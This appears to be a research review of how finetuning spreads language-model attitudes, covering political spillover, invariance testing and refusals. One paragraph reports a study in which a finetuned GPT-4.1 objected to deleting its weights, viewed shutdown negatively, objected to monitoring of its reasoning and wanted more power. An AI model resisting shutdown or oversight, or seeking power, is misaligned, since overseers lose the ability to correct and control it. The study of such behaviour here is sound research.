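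Three further tests do not use the judge's political scores. In the first, GPT-4.1 models chose between a left-wing and a right-wing option on 159 questions. The right-leaning model chose the left-wing option 23 per cent of the time, the balanced one 60 per cent and the left-leaning one 84 per cent. The gap between the right-leaning and left-leaning models is far too large to be a judge's error, but the paper does not report results for the base model, so we don't know how far each model moved.

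The second used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Graham and colleagues measured how closely each model's answers resembled those of Democrats and of Republicans, then subtracted the Republican figure from the Democratic one. This gap was 0.05 for the base model, 0.01 after right-leaning training and 0.07 after left-leaning training. The right-leaning model became more like Republicans (from 0.66 to 0.70) without becoming less like Democrats (0.71 before and after). The left-leaning model became slightly less like Democrats and much less like Republicans.

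The gap between the left- and right-leaning models also varied widely by topic on the Pew questions. It was 0.24 on a 2020 survey about guns, 0.14 on economic inequality and about zero on automation and trust in science. Part of this variation comes from the measure, which can hardly change on questions that both parties answer alike. The gap was also near zero on race in America, which is harder to reconcile with a single left-right trait because Democrats and Republicans disagree sharply about race.

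The third test was about physical directions. When asked which way to turn at a fork, right-leaning models chose "right" slightly more often than the base model did, and left-leaning models chose it less often. The two groups differed in the same way over "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", but not over "east" and "west". This looks more like an association between words than a political attitude, which suggests that one training set can have several kinds of effect.

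### What a count of categories leaves open

The breadth measure counts the categories in which a model's attitudes shifted significantly. The balanced model scored as high as the slanted ones because its shifts, though small, were significantly different from zero in all ten categories. Adding test questions makes smaller shifts detectable, so with enough questions almost any finetune would score ten out of ten.

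Graham and colleagues take the balanced model's shift to mean that even balanced economics has right-wing implications compared with what GPT-4.1 normally says. The shift could also have happened because the model learned to give both sides, which would move any model that starts on the left of this scale to the right. GPT-4.1 started slightly left of centre on new economics questions, at 0.54, and balanced training brought it to 0.50.

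The replication on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, fits this second reading closely. Gemma scored between 0.54 and 0.65 in 11 political categories before balanced training, and between 0.51 and 0.55 in all of them afterward. The categories that started furthest left moved the most, as they would if the model had become more even-handed about everything. That would be a change in how the model answers, which is the fourth explanation given for the six-statement questionnaire.

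Right-leaning economics moved Gemma by only −0.04 on average, less than the −0.06 from balanced economics, while left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09. The judge's scores therefore provide no evidence that the right-leaning data made Gemma more conservative than neutral data would have. In the forced choices, however, right-leaning training moved Gemma further right than balanced training did. Base Gemma leans left in its essays but chose the left-wing option only 39 per cent of the time. That share fell to 32 per cent after balanced training and 21 per cent after right-leaning training, and rose to 46 per cent after left-leaning training. Balanced training moved Gemma away from the midpoint here, so even-handedness is not the whole explanation.

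Tone may also explain part of the shift. Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style while keeping their content. The average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning data, from +0.19 to +0.16 for the left-leaning data, and from −0.05 to about −0.01 for the balanced data. The original academic prose was therefore associated with a larger shift in whichever direction the data leaned, rather than always to the right. If the rewriting changed only the tone, academic prose also seems to account for most of the balanced model's small rightward shift.

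The breadth measure also doesn't use loadings, so it can't be used to test whether a single trait moved. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's second test doesn't need loadings, and a rough version can be run on the table. If the right- and left-leaning models moved in opposite directions along one trait, the categories that moved most in one should also have moved most in the other. The correlation between the sizes of the two sets of shifts is zero. Criminal justice moved most under right-leaning training but only a middling amount under left-leaning training, and cultural taste moved least under right-leaning training but more than average under left-leaning training.

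Each model's pattern across the categories correlates at 0.88 with its own pattern in a second set of scores in the paper's appendix, so noise in the answers doesn't explain why the two models' patterns differ. Subtracting the balanced model's shifts, to remove effects common to all economics training, raises the correlation between the two models to 0.4. With only ten categories, that figure is compatible with anything from −0.3 to 0.8. The data therefore lend little support to a single trait with fixed loadings, but they don't rule one out.

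The negative control consisted of 46 prompts about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The economics models' scores on these prompts barely changed. This is limited evidence that their attitudes to these topics stayed the same, because the judge scored political lean. Neither answer about jigsaws has a political lean, so a model that had begun to call everything relaxing would still have passed.

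The same prompts behaved differently in a parallel experiment on food safety, where the judge scored answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). Training on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine raised the control score by 0.27, more than half of the 0.48 increase on health questions. Pseudoscientific advice raised the control score by 0.59, and plain scientific advice lowered it by 0.27. Because the magazine-style advice was accurate, much of what spread from it must have been its style. The pseudoscience model also scored 16 percentage points lower on the school mathematics test, so general damage to the model may have contributed to its result.

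Together, the opposed datasets and forced choices rule out a uniform response bias as the main cause of the economics results, and the preserved mathematics scores make a general collapse unlikely. Changes in tone and even-handedness account for some of the movement. The design can't distinguish a shift in one general trait from separate shifts in many attitudes, because right-leaning data could push each attitude to the right.

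### A spillover ratio for the economics models

Graham and colleagues do not calculate a spillover ratio, but it can be computed from the last two rows of the table. It is 0.88 for the right-leaning model (0.20/0.23, calculated before rounding) and 0.75 for the left-leaning one. The second set of scores gives 0.80 and 0.86, so the difference between left and right means little. The gap between the two models gives a better estimate because it removes any effect that both kinds of economics training share. The models ended up 0.40 apart on the ten other categories and 0.49 apart on economics, a ratio of 0.81.

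The denominator is the least reliable part of the ratio because it rests on only 25 economics questions. The 95 per cent interval for the right-leaning model's shift on those questions runs from −0.31 to −0.15, and that uncertainty alone would allow a ratio between about 0.65 and 1.35.

In people, the corresponding ratio for newspaper opinion pieces was close to zero, but this is only a rough comparison. The ratio depends on which questions are asked, and the experiments shared no questions. Technical questions about tax bases may also give a model little opportunity to sound left- or right-wing, which would shrink the denominator. In addition, people read only one article, while GPT-4.1 was trained on 200 slanted answers.

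Few-shot prompting, which puts training examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, is a closer parallel to reading an article. Graham and colleagues used it to measure what they call "generalisation amplification", or how much further finetuning shifts a model than prompting does. They showed the base model five question-and-answer pairs from the training data and told it to keep the same perspective and values on every topic, not only economics.

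| | Shift on economics | Average shift on ten other categories | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning data, finetuned | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.88 |
| Right-leaning data, five examples in the prompt | −0.22 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Left-leaning data, finetuned | +0.26 | +0.19 | 0.75 |
| Left-leaning data, five examples in the prompt | +0.22 | +0.15 | 0.69 |

Prompting moved the model almost as far on economics as finetuning did. With right-leaning examples, hardly any of the change reached other topics, even though the prompt included an instruction to generalize. With left-leaning examples, the change spread nearly as well from prompting as from finetuning. GPT-4.1 already leans left, so perhaps left-wing economic examples are enough to bring out opinions it already tends to express, while right-wing ones have to overcome its earlier training on each new topic. The comparison is imperfect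 because the prompt contained five examples and finetuning used 200.

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction finetuning will take. It worked for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it gave the wrong direction on criminal justice, where prompting moved the model 0.11 to the left and finetuning moved it 0.31 to the right in the same comparison.

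They also tried to reduce the spillover by mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its average shift (+0.10) and still moved significantly in all ten categories. The right-leaning model's average shift fell to −0.02, with significant changes only on the environment and science. The paper gives no economics scores for these mixed models, so mixing may have confined the change to economics or weakened the training's effect on every topic, leaving the spillover ratio unchanged.

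### Musical taste and sports teams

Statements of taste contain few arguments about policy, so training on them is a cleaner test of whether a model infers what sort of person the speaker is. Graham and colleagues wrote two sets of answers to 100 questions about music, one from a speaker who likes country music and wants children to hear real instruments and clean lyrics, and one from a speaker who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. GPT-4.1 moved by an average of −0.22 across the ten categories after training on the first set and +0.15 after training on the second. The country music data had at least as much effect as 200 free-market economics answers.

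In another dataset, a professor expressed disdain for anything but serious music. Training on it produced statistically significant shifts to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) and to the left on non-Western politics (+0.10) and the environment (+0.08). A single left-right trait would have moved these categories in the same direction, as it did with the economics data. The pattern makes more sense if the model was imitating a type of person with a presumed mix of conservative and liberal opinions, though two or more traits could also describe it.

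Finetuning on sports team preferences changed a model's political attitudes, but moved them neither left nor right overall. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Owen Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to support teams from the American South and another to support teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both moved in similar ways, and on some of his nine political questions they moved far from the base model. The base model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both finetuned models occasionally gave it a 1. Both often rated their support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0, where the base model gave it a 5. Their support for the right to bear arms and for abortion also increased.

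The two datasets differ only in region and have similar effects, so a political identity inferred from the region can't explain most of the change. A uniform preference for high or low numbers can't explain it either, because support for ICE fell while support for the right to bear arms rose. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the base model usually disclaims, or that they may have become less coherent, as some of their muddled explanations indicate.

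The training data may also have widened the spread of the model's political ratings. Every example asks the same question, "What's your favorite sports team?", and the roughly 100 examples in each set have different answers. A model can fit such data only by spreading its probability over many answers, and it may then do the same on new questions. Training a third copy on favourite colours or foods would be an easy way to check.

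The music and sports datasets differ in more than topic. The music answers contain reasons and a recognisable voice, while the sports answers are only team names. The experiments also used different models, so the different results may not mean that taste in music carries political information and taste in sport doesn't.

In survey research too, a change in how widely answers are spread can look like a change in attitudes. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* measured the distance between a small Llama model's answers and Americans' answers to Pew questions. The average distance was 0.22 for the base model and 0.13 for the finetuned one on unseen questions. Changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, reduced the distance to 0.17 with one temperature for all questions. Temperature can't change which answer is most likely,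 so more than half of the improvement from finetuning could be achieved without changing the model's most likely answer to any question.

The same model also became less certain and less accurate on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, which makes it more plausible that finetuning had flattened its answers to questions of every kind. The paper's experiments that trained on one survey topic and tested the others included no comparison with a temperature adjustment, so a change in answering style could be the reason nearly every topic improved. But the largest gains were between related subjects, such as from technology to the culture surrounding it, and a general flattening would not obviously favour those pairs.

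### Distance from the training topic

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) finetuned models on liberal and conservative conversations to test whether the effect weakens on less related topics. The ideological shift was largest on direct political questions and shrank as the questions became less related to politics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias.

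A second experiment in the paper trained models on invented documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed how the models talked about those subjects, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour on practical tasks. So finetuning doesn't automatically change everything a model does. The results may differ from those of training on conversations because the conversations expressed opinions while the documents presented facts, or because conversations resemble the later tests more than documents do.

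The conversations also affected the gender-bias task, so they probably changed more than a habit of answering questionnaires. The weaker effect on distant questions fits several explanations. Those questions could have lower loadings on one trait, lie further away in a network of separate attitudes, or share fewer words with the training data. The decline is also hard to see in the economics experiment. Training on left-leaning economics moved answers about history before 1900 by +0.23 and answers about the environment by +0.17, although environmental policy is surely closer to economics.

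### Claims to be conscious

Spread also occurs outside politics. In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short exchanges in which an AI says it is conscious, mixed with 600 ordinary ones, then tested it on 20 preferences and opinions. The finetuned model said it deserved moral consideration 63 per cent of the time, objected to having its weights deleted 33 per cent of the time, and viewed shutdown negatively 25 per cent of the time. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning only 2 per cent of the time. Graham and colleagues reproduce the results.

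Such uneven results are hard to attribute to a general readiness to agree. They would fit a general trait, such as regarding oneself as a person, if that trait had very little effect on objections to monitoring. They would fit separate attitudes equally well, because some of the opinions follow from the training claim by ordinary reasoning. For example, one might naturally infer that a conscious AI deserves moral consideration. The reproduced figures also lack results for the base model. The finetuned model's answers expressed care for humans 94 per cent of the time, but ordinary GPT-4.1's answers might well do so just as often.

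Graham and colleagues repeated the test with ten of the training examples in a prompt. The average rate was 27 per cent, close to the 32 per cent for finetuning, and the two sets of rates correlated at 0.78 across the 20 items. Telling GPT-4.1 to pretend to be conscious gave an average of 82 per cent. The examples predicted the finetuning results much better than the instruction did, though not for every item. With examples in the prompt, the model expressed a desire for more power 87 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent after finetuning.

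### From questionnaire ratings to moral judgements

A shift on a questionnaire matters more if it also changes what a model does. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, addressed this by using a questionnaire as the training data. They wrote 594 statements expressing the ten values in Schwartz's circle, such as achievement, security and conformity. For each value, they trained three small open-weight models to give that value's statements the lowest rating, 1 out of 6, and to keep their original ratings for the other nine values.

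On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by an average of 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model, while ratings of the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points. Dividing the change in the other values by the change in the target value gives ratios between 0.07 and 0.23. These are far lower than the ratios in the political experiments, but the two sets aren't comparable because this training explicitly held the other values in place. The results do show that finetuning can change one attitude and leave most of the rest where they were, at least when a developer knows which ones to protect.

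Because the averages ignore the direction of each change, they include random variation and can't show whether lowering one value raised its opposite, as Schwartz's theory would predict.

To look beyond questionnaires, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has only recently got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who values security highly should side with the writer, while someone who doesn't should be more inclined to side with the friend. Nie and colleagues measured how much probability moved towards the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, and a move to a neutral verdict counted for partial credit.

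The average gain was 5 per cent for Falcon3 7B, 11 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 19 per cent for Qwen3 8B, compared with a copy of each model trained on the same questionnaire with its original ratings. This comparison excludes any effect of the format alone. The gains remained when neutral verdicts scored zero, so greater hedging is not the main reason for them. A preference for low numbers can't be the cause either, since the verdicts weren't numbers. However, if indifference to a value usually implies the same verdict, such as siding against the writer, a model that had merely become harsher would also show a gain.

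Conformity was the exception. Its ratings fell on the questionnaire, but all three models' verdicts moved 2 to 4 per cent in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that three quarters of the conformity statements used words such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", while statements about most other values more often described actions. They rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions and trained the models again, and the verdicts then moved 2 to 4 per cent in the expected direction. When they made the opposite change to statements about universalism, the concern for all people and nature, a 15 per cent gain in Qwen3 8B became a 12 per cent loss.

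Some of the changes also carried over to text adventure games in which a player earns points by reaching goals. In all three cases, models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points. Training models to rate power low had no consistent effect on their scores or on how much power they sought. The statements about power mostly concerned wealth, reputation and legitimate authority, whereas the games measured power-seeking by the player's actions.

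## Invariance tests: whether the items measure the same thing before and after finetuning

Most finetuning experiments ask the base and finetuned models the same questions and treat any difference in the answers as a change in attitude. This assumes that the questions measure the same thing in both models. Psychometricians have a standard sequence of tests for this assumption, but as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published results from the full sequence for a language model before and after finetuning. The available evidence comes from studies of people, comparisons of people with models, and finetuning experiments that address part of the problem.

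### The invariance sequence

The psychometrician William Meredith gave the usual definition of measurement invariance in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply it to language models:

F(y | θ, g) = F(y | θ)

Here y stands for the answers, θ for the trait position, g for the group (such as base or finetuned) and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that once we know a respondent's trait position, knowing its group doesn't help predict its answers. If a base model and a finetuned model with the same left-right position have different expected answers to the statement on rent controls, the equation fails and that statement shows differential item functioning.

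Researchers can't check this directly, because they never observe θ. They fit a factor model to both groups at once and, step by step, force more of its parameters to be equal across the groups. If the fit gets noticeably worse at some step, the parameters they just constrained probably differ between the groups.

| Step | What must be equal in both groups | What passing allows a researcher to compare |
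|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How much the trait varies within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trait positions |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Raw questionnaire scores |

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) uses these four steps to compare people with simulated respondents. A researcher who claims that finetuning moved a model to the right needs the scalar step, because the claim is about average trait positions. For answers on a 1-to-5 scale, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends testing thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the trait position at which a respondent switches from one answer to the next, such as from 3 to 4.

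Deciding whether the fit has worsened is partly a matter of convention. The traditional chi-square test rejects trivial differences when the sample is large. In a survey of 820 Peruvian students, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI* found that forcing intercepts to be equal across types of university worsened the fit significantly (p = 0.02), although the comparative fit index did not change. Many researchers therefore rely on that index:

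CFI = 1 − (χ²_model − df_model) / (χ²_null − df_null)

χ² measures misfit, df is the number of degrees of freedom, and the null model treats the items as unrelated. A common rule, which *Plausible but Not Valid* credits to Cheung and Rensvold, accepts a step if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* also lets the RMSEA, another index of misfit, rise by up to 0.015, but adds that experts agree on neither the best indices nor the cut-offs. *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* lets the CFI fall by 0.02, so a result could fail by one rule and pass by the other.

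The CFI rule is also more lenient for some questionnaires than for others. A step can add up to 20 units of misfit and still pass if the denominator in the formula is 2,000, and up to 60 if it is 6,000, as it might be for a longer questionnaire or one with stronger correlations. The test can therefore miss a change in the meaning of one statement among a hundred others.

If finetuning raises every item's intercept in proportion to its loading, no cut-off can distinguish the result from a shift in the trait. A general readiness to agree would have this effect on a questionnaire whose items are all keyed in the same direction and have similar loadings. Passing the scalar step therefore does not rule out response bias unless the questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items.

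### How one intercept creates a false shift

Suppose that finetuning on economics prose changes only how a model interprets "harm" in the statement "Rent controls do more harm than good". The model's expected answer to that statement rises from 3.1 to 4.1, whatever its trait position, and its answers to the other five statements in the questionnaire stay the same.

A researcher who assumes invariance and uses the one-factor scoring described earlier will estimate that the trait shifted 0.90/2.90, or 0.31, units to the right. The researcher would then expect agreement with longer prison sentences to have risen by 0.19 and agreement with rehabilitation to have fallen by 0.19, but neither has changed.

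The scalar step reveals the error because, with equal intercepts, a single trait shift has to account for the average change in every statement. A shift of 1.11 units would explain the rise in agreement on rents, but it should also have raised agreement on profits by 1.22 points. This repeats the proportionality test, except that the researcher now estimates the loadings in both models and checks that they match. Once the researcher lets the intercept for rents differ between the models, the estimated trait shift falls to zero. Psychometricians call this partial invariance, and the fear-of-missing-out study lets intercepts differ only where both the data and theory justify it.

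### True change, recalibration and redefinition

Researchers who evaluated training programmes in organisations met the same difficulty in the 1970s. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change that can occur between two rounds of a questionnaire. Alpha change is a real change in the level of the thing being measured, on a scale that keeps its meaning. Beta change is a recalibration of the scale, as when a manager who has learned what good communication looks like rates the same office 3 instead of 4. Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept itself.

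A finetuned model that has moved to the right shows alpha change. A model that holds the same views but now answers "strongly agree" where it used to answer "agree" shows beta change. Gamma change could occur if "fairness" came to mean reward for contribution instead of equal shares. The model's answers about fairness would then correlate with a different set of opinions.

Invariance tests can partly separate the three kinds of change. Redefinition tends to change which items belong together or how strongly they load, so it should appear at the configural or metric step. Recalibration usually changes intercepts, although a respondent who starts to use more of the scale may change the loadings too. A researcher can interpret any remaining change as alpha change, with the caveat that the tests can't detect intercept shifts that are proportional to the loadings.

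Intelligence testing provides the best-known example of a rising score that failed an invariance test. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, and psychologists disagreed about whether people had become more intelligent. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?* (Wicherts et al., 2004) rejected invariance between generations in five sets of Dutch, Danish and Estonian test results. Some subtests, but not all, had become easier for people with the same level of the underlying abilities, so a rise in those abilities could not fully explain the rise in total scores.

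An average political score can mislead in the same way if finetuning makes a few statements easier to agree with. But rejecting invariance doesn't show that the trait stayed the same. People might have become somewhat more able as well as better at particular subtests, and a finetuned model might have moved to the right while also changing how it interprets a few statements.

### Respondents for a before-and-after test

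You can't detect a changed loading from average answers alone. Suppose finetuning doubles the loading for the statement about prison sentences from 0.6 to 1.2. A model at zero on the trait still answers 2.4. But when it plays a character one unit further right, its answer rises from 3.0 before finetuning to 3.6 after, and for a character one unit further left it falls from 1.8 to 1.2. The metric step therefore needs respondents at different positions on the trait, which a single model answering as itself does not provide.

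The solution that takes the least work is to give each model the same personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gave the same 100 character descriptions to three versions of each of four models: the original, one finetuned on insecure code and one finetuned on secure code. Each version, playing each character, rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 per cent of its answers, compared with 48 per cent after finetuning on secure code and 73 per cent after finetuning on insecure code.

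This was not a general failure to follow the answer format, because all three versions of GPT-4o scored 300 out of 300 on a test that asked them to look up a number in a table and return it in the same format. It also appeared outside the moral questionnaire. On a personality questionnaire, the share of extreme answers was about 30 per cent in the original model, 27 per cent after finetuning on secure code and 60 per cent after finetuning on insecure code.

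Costa and Vicente analysed how extreme and how repeatable the answers were, but not whether the items kept their meaning. The characters might have moved further apart morally, or the model might have changed how it used the scale. The metric step could not fully separate these explanations, because doubling every loading is mathematically the same as doubling every character's distance from the average. It could detect stretching that affected some items more than others. With so many answers at 0 or 5, a threshold-based statistical model would be safer than a linear one.

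Political finetuning might change the assistant's own answers without changing how it portrays a conservative farmer, so a researcher should also ask the questions without a persona and check whether those answers fit the intercepts and loadings estimated from the personas. A hundred personas is also a small sample by the standards of human research. Cipriani and colleagues say that guidelines often recommend ten respondents per item or at least about 300 in total.

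Different random seeds are less promising because repeated runs of one model often vary too little, as the attempts to recover human factors showed. A researcher could create many slightly different finetuned models by varying the finetuning seed. But they would all share one base model, so there would be no variation from which to estimate the loadings before finetuning.

Using separately finetuned copies of a model as respondents avoids both role play and this imbalance. The researcher could train 300 copies, each on a different unrelated subject, question them all, then give every copy the same economics training and question them again. The design would be expensive, and the copies might differ too little in their politics to reveal a political trait.

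### Why paired answers need a longitudinal model

In the persona and family designs, each respondent appears twice, so the two sets of answers are not independent. A character who is a landlord may dislike rent controls more than her general politics would suggest, both before and after finetuning. In the factor model, that dislike is part of the error on the rents statement, and it makes the two errors correlate:

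Cov(εᵢⱼ before, εᵢⱼ after) ≠ 0

A longitudinal factor model can let the errors for the same item correlate over time. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale*, for example, does this across four rounds of a survey while testing the loadings and intercepts in sequence. A model for two independent groups can't include these correlations because it treats the responses before and after finetuning as independent.

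Leaving the correlations out can greatly change the results. In *Social Emotional Learning Competencies in Belize Children*, one factor's correlation between two rounds was 0.12 when the model included those correlations and 0.59 when it left them out. The overall fit hardly worsened, so the researchers would not have caught the problem using the usual cut-offs. A similar mistake with personas could make their political positions look much more stable than they are.

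Pairing also makes the estimate of the average change more precise. Suppose that answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1 across 100 personas and that answers before and after finetuning correlate at 0.8. The standard error of the average change is then 0.06. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives 0.14, so a real shift of 0.2 could be missed.

### Choosing anchor items

To tell a trait shift from changes in particular items, a researcher has to assume that some items, called anchor items, have not changed in meaning. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the anchor items, using the example in which only the answer on rents rose, by one point.

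| Anchor items | Estimated trait shift | Profits | Rents | Sentences | Environment | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | +1.11 | −1.22 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.44 | +0.67 |
| All five | +0.31 | −0.34 | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Sentences, environment, rehabilitation | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The five rightmost columns show the change that the trait shift does not explain. With rents as the anchor, a researcher would conclude that the model had moved far to the right and that four other items had changed their meaning. The puzzles statement can't serve as an anchor because its loading is zero, which means it carries no information about the trait, but it is a useful control for response bias.

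A common way to find anchors is to test each item against all the others and keep the four with the least evidence of differential item functioning. *Anchor Point Selection* warns that this method assumes the items' own changes cancel out, and that it produces many false alarms when they don't. One-sided finetuning is likely to violate that assumption. For example, finetuning on 200 answers that all favour markets will probably push the economics items in the same direction.

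*Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items* describes an alternative that starts with all the items as possible anchors. The researcher removes the item with the strongest evidence of a change, refits the model and repeats. In the example, the rents statement has the largest unexplained change when all five items are anchors, so it would be removed first, and the estimated shift would then fall to zero. But *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that such methods implicitly rely on a reasonably large set of unaffected items.

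An analyst can also do without named anchors by choosing the trait shift that leaves the smallest sum of absolute unexplained changes. For the three shifts in the table, the sums are 3.00, 1.56 and 1.00, so this method also gives a shift of zero. It assumes that a few large item changes are more likely than many small ones. If finetuning changed most of the attitudes separately but in a common direction, the method could wrongly treat those changes as a trait shift.

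The number of unaffected items may be small even when their content hardly changes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used language models as respondents and compared translated test questions with the English originals. After correction with anchors, 48 per cent of mathematics items and 32 per cent of general knowledge items differed significantly in difficulty. Across both tests, the average difference equalled about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. Finetuning differs from translation, but this result makes it risky to assume that finetuning will leave most items unaffected.

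For a finetuning study, the best candidates for anchors are items outside the target topic that the researcher has tested in a pilot experiment. The researcher could train some copies of the model on a balanced version of the economics data and others on an unrelated subject, then keep the political items whose answers don't change. Slanted training could still change those answers, so the researcher should repeat the analysis with several sets of anchors chosen in advance and treat a trait shift that depends on one set as unproven.

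### When a failure of invariance is part of the spread

In most human research, an item that changes for reasons other than the trait is a nuisance, and researchers may drop it. In a study of spread, that change may be part of the result. Suppose the anchors indicate a trait shift of 0.3, but agreement with longer prison sentences rises by 0.50. With a loading of 0.6, the trait shift explains 0.18 of the rise, and the remaining 0.32 is specific to the item. Someone who asks the finetuned model about burglars will get answers affected by the full 0.50 rise.

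Dropping the item would understate how far the training spread. It would also favour the latent-trait view, because if a researcher removes every item that moved out of proportion, the remaining items will look as if only a trait had moved. It is safer to keep all the items and report the raw change, the part the trait shift explains, and the remainder. The spillover ratio requires the raw changes, while a forecast for an untested topic requires the part due to the trait, plus an allowance for the size of the remainders.

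The remainder can be either a new attitude or a change in how the model interprets the words. A model that has come to oppose rent controls should also agree that they "make cities worse off" and argue against them in an essay. If a model's agreement rises only for statements that contain "harm", the training has more likely changed how it interprets that word. Neither result would be a shift in the general trait, but a new attitude would matter much more to users.

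A second measure of the same qualities can help show whether questionnaire items still measure the same thing after finetuning. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Questionnaire scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 0.88 points. On a second measure of these qualities, scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, with an average change of zero.

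Much of the apparent gain in kindness may therefore have been specific to the questionnaires. The comparison is inexact because one set of scores is in rating points and the other is standardised, and standardising could hide a rise in all scores at once. Instruction tuning is also far broader than training on one topic. But the comparison shows that training can change a questionnaire score greatly without a matching change elsewhere, which an invariance test confined to the questionnaire might miss.

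### Refusals as missing data

Each refusal leaves a missing data point, and finetuning can change how often a model refuses. Wachter and colleagues let six models respond freely to 105 statements, then had another model classify each answer as strongly agreeing, agreeing, disagreeing, strongly disagreeing or declining to take a position.

| Version | GPT-3.5 refusals | Llama 3.2 1B refusals |
|---|---|---|
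| Unaltered | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Finetuned to lean left | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Finetuned to lean right | 1.66% | 12.56% |

Training GPT-3.5 to lean left or right almost eliminated its refusals. The two versions' refusal rates differ by just over one percentage point, and both are more than 90 points below the original model's. So the largest change in the model's behaviour was almost the same whichever way it was trained to lean.

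Wachter and colleagues modelled refusals first, with the two-parameter item response model from earlier, which can also be written as

P(refusal on item i) = exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)) / (1 + exp(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)))

The minus sign in the paper's denominator must be a mistake, because it would make the probability −1.58 when aᵢ(θ − bᵢ) equals 1. The researchers fitted the model with standard software, so the misprint probably did not affect their results. They describe θ as a score for ideological bias, but at this stage it represents a tendency to refuse. They then fitted a separate model to the remaining answers to estimate left-right position.

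Recording refusals separately is better than scoring them at the midpoint, but it doesn't recover the missing answers. The original GPT-3.5 took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements per run, while the finetuned versions took a position on nearly all of them. If the original model answered only the least controversial statements, a direct comparison would mix a change in attitude with a change in which statements are counted.

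The possible error is very large. If the unaltered model's few answers averaged zero on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), its average could have been anywhere from −0.93 to +0.93 had it answered everything. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested. This fairly describes what users would read, since a refusal expresses no view, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would have been balanced if it had answered.

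Researchers can narrow the gap by comparing the two versions only on statements that both usually answer, and by reporting the refusal rate as a separate result. They can also compare the left- and right-leaning finetunes with each other, since both answer almost everything.

The study can't show whether the statements measure the same thing before and after finetuning. Wachter and colleagues assumed invariance by estimating one discrimination and one difficulty per item for all six models together. The 630 sets of answers came from only those six models, which are too few for a proper test.

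### Invariance between people and models

Comparisons of people with models are more common, and most have found differences. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people and had them answer personality questionnaires as those people. They used a version of the invariance sequence with groups of closely connected items in place of factors. On the first questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the expected five groups whatever information it received, and other models sometimes did. No comparison with people passed the metric step. More than half the items differed significantly in their loadings, which were often stronger in the models.

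Cipriani and colleagues got a more favourable result. In each study, they had GPT-4o-mini impersonate about 300 British adults of specified age, sex and ethnicity, and averaged the answers to three versions of the prompt. Across four studies, they report consistent configural and metric invariance between the simulated and real respondents, and scalar invariance for the two questionnaires they developed from simulated answers. But the simulated answers reproduced the intended factor structure in only three of the four studies, and the simulated scores were spread differently from the human scores.

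The two results may differ because they come from different questionnaires, or because averaging over prompts removes some of the effects of wording. Samples of about 300 also have limited power to detect small differences in loadings. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, simulated employees used a narrower part of the answer scale than real ones, with a standard deviation within each questionnaire of 0.79 compared with 1.19. A score of 4 may therefore be more unusual for a simulated employee than for a real one.

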